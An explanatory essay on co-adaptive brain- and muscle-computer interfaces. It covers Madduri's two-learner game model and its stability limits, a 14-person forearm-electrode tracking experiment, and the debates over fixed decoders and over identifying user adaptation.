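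Adapting a decoder usually requires information about what the user was trying to do. In a laboratory, the program has the target's position and can be set to assume that the user is trying to move towards it. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* points out that this may not work when the user's goal is less clear. Decoders that turn brain signals into speech have the same difficulty, because the program often has to infer the intended word. If it infers the wrong word, the decoder may be trained on the mistake. *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of such interfaces, recommends cautious updates, partly because rapid ones can disrupt what the user has learned.

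### A model with two gains

Madduri models the two learners as players in a game. In the simplest version there is one signal and one direction. The user turns the target's position into a signal with gain E, and the decoder turns the signal into the cursor's position with gain D. If the target is at 1, the cursor ends up at E × D. Both players want to reduce the squared error, but each also pays a penalty λ for its own effort:

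user's cost = (1 − ED)² + λE²
decoder's cost = (1 − ED)² + λD²

A large E means that the user works her muscles hard, and a large D means that the decoder amplifies her signals strongly. To find where learning stops, we set the slope of each cost to zero:

D(1 − ED) = λE
E(1 − ED) = λD

Apart from the case where both gains are zero, these equations require E and D to be equal, and then 1 − E² = λ. The two learners therefore settle at:

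E = D = √(1 − λ)

This is a Nash equilibrium. Reversing both signs gives another, in which the user pushes the wrong way and the decoder inverts her signal. If λ is 1 or more, the effort outweighs its benefit, and both gains fall to zero.

Whether the learners reach the equilibrium depends on how fast they learn. Suppose each repeatedly adjusts its gain in the direction that lowers its cost, with a learning rate α:

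new E = E + 2α × [D(1 − ED) − λE]
new D = D + 2α × [E(1 − ED) − λD]

Madduri works out the stability of this process for λ = 0.5 and λ = 0. The same calculation covers the values in between. Near the equilibrium, let ε and δ be the small amounts by which E and D differ from their final values. Then, approximately:

new ε = (1 − 2α)ε − α(2 − 4λ)δ
new δ = (1 − 2α)δ − α(2 − 4λ)ε

Adding the two lines shows that ε + δ is multiplied by 1 − 4α(1 − λ) at each step. Subtracting them shows that ε − δ is multiplied by 1 − 4αλ. Both deviations die out only if these factors lie between −1 and 1, which gives the limit:

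α < 2 / (2 + |2 − 4λ|)

| Penalty λ | Final gains E and D | Share of the distance the cursor covers | Highest stable α | Steps to halve ε − δ when α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.87 | 75% | 0.67 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 95% | 0.53 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% | 0.51 | 69 |

As λ approaches zero, the limit approaches 1/2 because both learners correct for the same error, as the tank operator and her controller did with the limescale. With almost no penalty, a single learner with α = 0.6 corrects for 120% of the error at each step. It overshoots by a fifth, but the error soon disappears. Two such learners together correct for 240%, so each error is 1.4 times as large as the last and in the opposite direction.

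A penalty of 0.5 removes the conflict because a small change in one gain no longer alters the best value of the other. If the decoder's gain rises a little, the user needs less effort to reach the target, but each unit of effort also achieves more, and the two effects cancel. However, with this penalty the cursor covers only half the distance to the target. A designer who wants accurate tracking has to use a small penalty, which lowers the maximum learning rates.

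Without a penalty, the gains have no single end point. A user with a gain of 2 and a decoder with a gain of 0.5 track the target perfectly, as does any other pair whose product is 1. Random changes can move the gains from one such pair to another, and the error does not push them back. Madduri calls this case unstable, although strictly the gains only wander. The wandering can still cause instability, because the limit on the learning rate α with no penalty is 1/(E² + D²). This limit is 0.5 when both gains are 1 but 0.24 when they are 2 and 0.5, so a learning rate of 0.3 might work well at first and produce growing oscillations later.

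The user and the decoder can learn at different rates. When λ is close to zero, their rates must add up to less than 1 for the system to be stable. A decoder with a rate of 0.6 is stable with a user who learns at 0.3, but not with one who learns at 0.5. With λ at 0.25, the same decoder is stable with any user whose rate is below about 0.73.

Müller, Vidaurre and colleagues (2017), in *A mathematical model for the two-learners problem*, had earlier studied two linear learners that share one measure of error. In their simulations, the learners easily stalled or got out of step at some settings, but they converged quickly over a broad range of middling learning rates for the machine. This range depended little on the person. The result fits the limits above, since a decoder at 0.3 is stable with most users and one at 0.9 with very few. A very slow decoder is also stable, but it leaves the user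 with poor initial settings for longer. Müller and colleagues then tested people who controlled a distorted cursor, and middling rates again gave the best performance and the best ratings.

### Fourteen people with 64 electrodes

Madduri tested the model's predictions on 14 volunteers. Each wore a sheet of 64 electrodes on the dominant forearm and tried to keep a cursor on a target that followed an unpredictable path, much as in the tracking experiments. Each trial lasted five minutes. The decoder started with random weights, so the cursor was hard to control at first, but participants knew that control would probably improve.

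About every 20 seconds, the program calculated the decoder that would have done best on the muscle signals it had just recorded. "Best" meant sending the cursor towards the target with small weights. The program then moved part of the way to that decoder:

new D = (1 − s) × old D + s × best D for the last 20 seconds

The slow decoder moved a quarter of the way (s = 0.25) and the fast one three quarters (s = 0.75). Madduri also compared two penalties on the decoder's weights, one ten times as large as the other, and two sets of random starting weights. Each participant used all eight combinations in one block of trials and again in a second block.

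Tracking improved during the trials, significantly more so with the slow decoder (p = 0.0001). Neither the starting weights (p = 0.67) nor the penalty (p = 0.33) detectably affected the improvement.

The comparison of speeds is solid but narrow. Madduri had tried three speeds in pilot tests, found that only the fastest impaired control, and kept the fastest and slowest for the main experiment. That experiment confirms that a decoder which moves three quarters of the way every 20 seconds is too fast for beginners. It does not show that slower is always better, because nobody in it used a decoder that moved less than a quarter of the way in that time.

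Noise is at least as likely to have caused the fast decoder's failure as overshooting by the two learners. Near the equilibrium of the one-dimensional model, moving a share s of the way to the best gain is equivalent to a learning rate of s/2. The fast decoder's rate would be 0.375, which is stable even without a penalty unless the user overshoots her own best gain by more than a quarter. Twenty seconds of muscle signals give an imperfect estimate of the best decoder, and if the errors in successive estimates are independent, the fast decoder's weights will fluctuate about twice as much as the slow one's. Madduri also suggests that slow adaptation may suffer less from random fluctuations in muscle activity.

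Those fluctuations would also make the decoder harder to learn. In the reaching experiments, people learned little from a push that did not last, and a participant who adjusts to one set of weights gains little if most of that set has been replaced 20 seconds later. However, Madduri notes that some of the best decoders for brain implants adapt rapidly. Users of those decoders are usually more experienced than these 14 volunteers and may learn at a different rate.

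### Shifting effort to the user

The penalty had little effect on tracking, but it did affect how the user and the decoder shared the work. If they have separate penalties λ_E and λ_D, the model predicts:

E / D = √(λ_D / λ_E)
1 − ED = √(λ_E × λ_D)

Suppose both penalties are 0.1, so both gains are 0.95 and the cursor covers 90% of the distance. If the designer raises the decoder's penalty to 0.4, the decoder's gain falls to 0.63 and the user's rises to 1.26. The user works a third harder, and the cursor covers 80% of the distance.

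The experiment agreed with the first prediction. With the higher penalty, the decoder's weights were smaller and the participants' estimated gain was larger (p < 0.05). The lack of an effect on tracking is weaker evidence, because Madduri had used pilot tests to choose two penalties that would not affect tracking.

Participants did not fully make up for the weaker decoder, so the cursor moved more slowly. When the decoder amplified their signals more, some participants put in less effort and kept the cursor at about the same speed. Others worked as hard as before and went faster, and the rest did some of both. The model has no term for speed, so it can't predict these preferences. Madduri sorted the participants into groups by eye, and with 14 people the boundaries between the groups are uncertain.

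A designer could use the penalty to reduce a tired user's effort or to make a patient in rehabilitation use a weak muscle more. Samuel Burden, who also worked on the cost game, gives rehabilitation as an example in Gillam (2026), *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, a University of Washington article on the published version of this work. Madduri, Burden, Amy Orsborn and their colleagues published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as a framework to "predict and shape" what people and adaptive interfaces do together. Orsborn says in the article that engineers previously had no principled way to design such interfaces. Meta Reality Labs Research helped fund the study, Orsborn advises Meta Reality Labs, and Meta sells a wristband that reads muscle signals.

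The decoder adapted in all eight conditions, so the experiment can compare ways of adapting, but not an adaptive decoder with a good fixed one.

### The case for a fixed decoder

Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, argue that an adaptive decoder cannot do better than the best fixed one if the user fully learns the fixed one. Co-adaptation ends with a pair consisting of the user's way of producing signals and the decoder's weights. A designer who knows enough can calculate the best such pair in advance, install its decoder and leave the user to learn the matching way of producing signals. Co-adaptation is one way to search for this pair, with the user and the decoder taking turns to improve, but it might stop at a worse pair.

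In the one-dimensional model with λ at 0.25, when the user and decoder both learn, each settles at a gain of 0.87. If the designer instead fixes the decoder at 0.87, the user's best gain is also 0.87, and the cursor covers the same 75% of the distance. The user's learning rate can then be as high as 1 instead of 0.67. A decoder fixed at 2 would suit the user better, since she would need a gain of only 0.47 and the cursor would cover 94% of the distance. In practice, a decoder gain that high would also amplify the noise in her muscle signals, which the model leaves out.

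Merel and colleagues include noise in their calculation, which favours the clearest signals even if using them feels unnatural. They tested it on four people, using a camera to turn their body movements into six noisy artificial "neural" signals. In one version, moving the right hand sideways produced a noisy signal and moving it up and down produced a clean one, so the best decoder required people to move the hand up and down to send the cursor left or right. After a few minutes of practice, people generally hit targets faster with the calculated decoders than with decoders fitted to their natural movements. The exceptions were mostly cases where someone's natural movements already used a clean signal.

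This is good evidence that people can learn an unnatural decoder, at least in one dimension. But both decoders stayed fixed while people used them, so the experiment did not test the main claim. Participants always used the calculated decoder second, so practice may have helped, although two other people who alternated between the decoders also did better with the calculated one. Because Merel and colleagues generated the signals themselves, the assumptions of their theory held automatically.

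Outside the simulator, several of those assumptions can fail, most importantly the assumption that the signals keep the same statistics. Suppose an electrode shifts and the user's signal halves while the decoder's gain stays at 0.87. In the one-dimensional model with λ at 0.25, the user raises her gain to 0.99, but the cursor now covers only 43% of the distance. Doubling the decoder's gain would restore the old response. A fixed decoder that works best on Monday may be a poor one by Friday, although this could also be an argument for recalculating it every morning rather than adapting it continuously.

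The designer also has to know what the user wants. Merel and colleagues assume that the user wants to minimise squared error, but Madduri's participants traded speed against effort in different ways. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) criticises earlier theory for assuming that the decoder has access to the user's measure of success, and proves that under milder assumptions co-adaptation can do better than learning with a fixed decoder. The two results need not conflict, because Merel and colleagues compare co-adaptation with the best possible fixed decoder, which a designer may be unable to identify without knowing the user's aims.

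Finally, the user must be able to learn the matching signals, and be willing to practise until she has. Merel and colleagues limit how far her brain signals can depart from their usual pattern, but they do not model how she gets from her first attempt to the best one. That process can matter, since in a 2019 brain-interface study cited by Madduri, gradual changes to the decoder helped users learn mappings that were difficult at first. An adaptive decoder could therefore help her learn even if a fixed one would work just as well in the end.

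Merel and colleagues anticipated much of this. They accept that the calculation may be intractable, and that designers may not know the user's aims or the limits on her learning. But they reply that designers of co-adaptive decoders lack the same knowledge, and still have to choose what the decoder minimises and how quickly it adapts. This reply is fair about aims and limits, but less convincing about drift, which an adaptive decoder can follow without anyone predicting it. A co-adaptive decoder can also allow for the user's learning when it updates, which improved performance in the simulations of an earlier paper, *A multi-agent control framework for co-adaptation in brain-computer interfaces*.

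### Who adapted?

When a person and a decoder improve together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Merel and colleagues noted that the result may be no better when both change than when only one does. Researchers have a record of the decoder's changes but have to infer the user's from her behaviour.

Madduri used a linear regression to estimate how strongly each muscle signal depended on the target's position and speed and on the cursor's errors in both, for each 20-second period in which the decoder stayed fixed. The estimates explained on average 72% of the variation in the cursor's position and 75% of the variation in its velocity. They changed during a trial, and changed less with the fast decoder. Madduri took this as evidence that users adapted, and that the fast decoder disrupted their adaptation. The preprint of the 2026 paper, *Predicting and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions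 in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, concludes that properties of the interface can shape user behaviour.

Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that the regression does not isolate changes in the user. When the decoder changes, the cursor makes different errors, so the user responds to different situations. The estimate of the user's behaviour can then change even if the user's way of responding has not.

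Suppose a user tenses a muscle by one unit for each centimetre of error, but never by more than two units. Early in a trial, while the decoder is poor, the errors are about 4 cm in either direction, so she responds with two units and a regression gives a gain of 0.5. Later, when the decoder has improved, the errors are about 1 cm, so she responds with one unit and the regression gives a gain of 1. Her gain appears to have doubled, although she followed the same rule throughout.

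Waggoner's formal proof shows that the regression can also make the opposite mistake and miss real changes. It gives the same answer for a user whose rule never changes and for one whose rule varies in ways that cancel out within each 20-second period. The regression is less likely to show false changes for a user who responds strictly in proportion to what she sees, because a straight line has the same slope for large and small errors. The objection is therefore more serious the further real responses depart from a straight line, and the regression leaves about a quarter of the cursor's movement unexplained.

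The results on effort are open to a similar doubt, because a user may work harder without having learned anything. If the decoder amplifies muscle signals less, the cursor lags further behind the target, and a user who always tenses her muscles in proportion to the error will tense them more. This may not matter to a designer who only wants a patient to use a muscle more, but it does if the patient is supposed to keep the new habit after taking the electrodes off.

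Stronger evidence of learning by the user is that Madduri's participants tracked better in the second block of trials than in the first, both halfway through a trial and at the end. The program reset the decoder to random weights before every trial, so the decoder could not have carried anything over, and both blocks contained the same combinations of settings. The participants must have carried something over themselves, most plausibly a better way of using their muscles. This shows that they learned over the session, but not how much they adapted within a trial or whether the fast decoder held them back.

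Waggoner accepts that the decoder's settings affected how the person and the machine behaved together, and attributes the problem to the experimental design rather than the game-theory framework. Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder that don't depend on what the user does. Like the tank operator's probing, these changes would reveal more but make control slightly worse. Waggoner also suggests running longer experiments in which the program resets the decoder less often, so that lasting changes in the user are easier to distinguish from temporary ones.

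A simpler test would be to save the decoder from the second minute of a trial and reuse it unchanged in the fifth. If the participant then controls the cursor better than she did in the second minute, the decoder cannot be the reason for the improvement.
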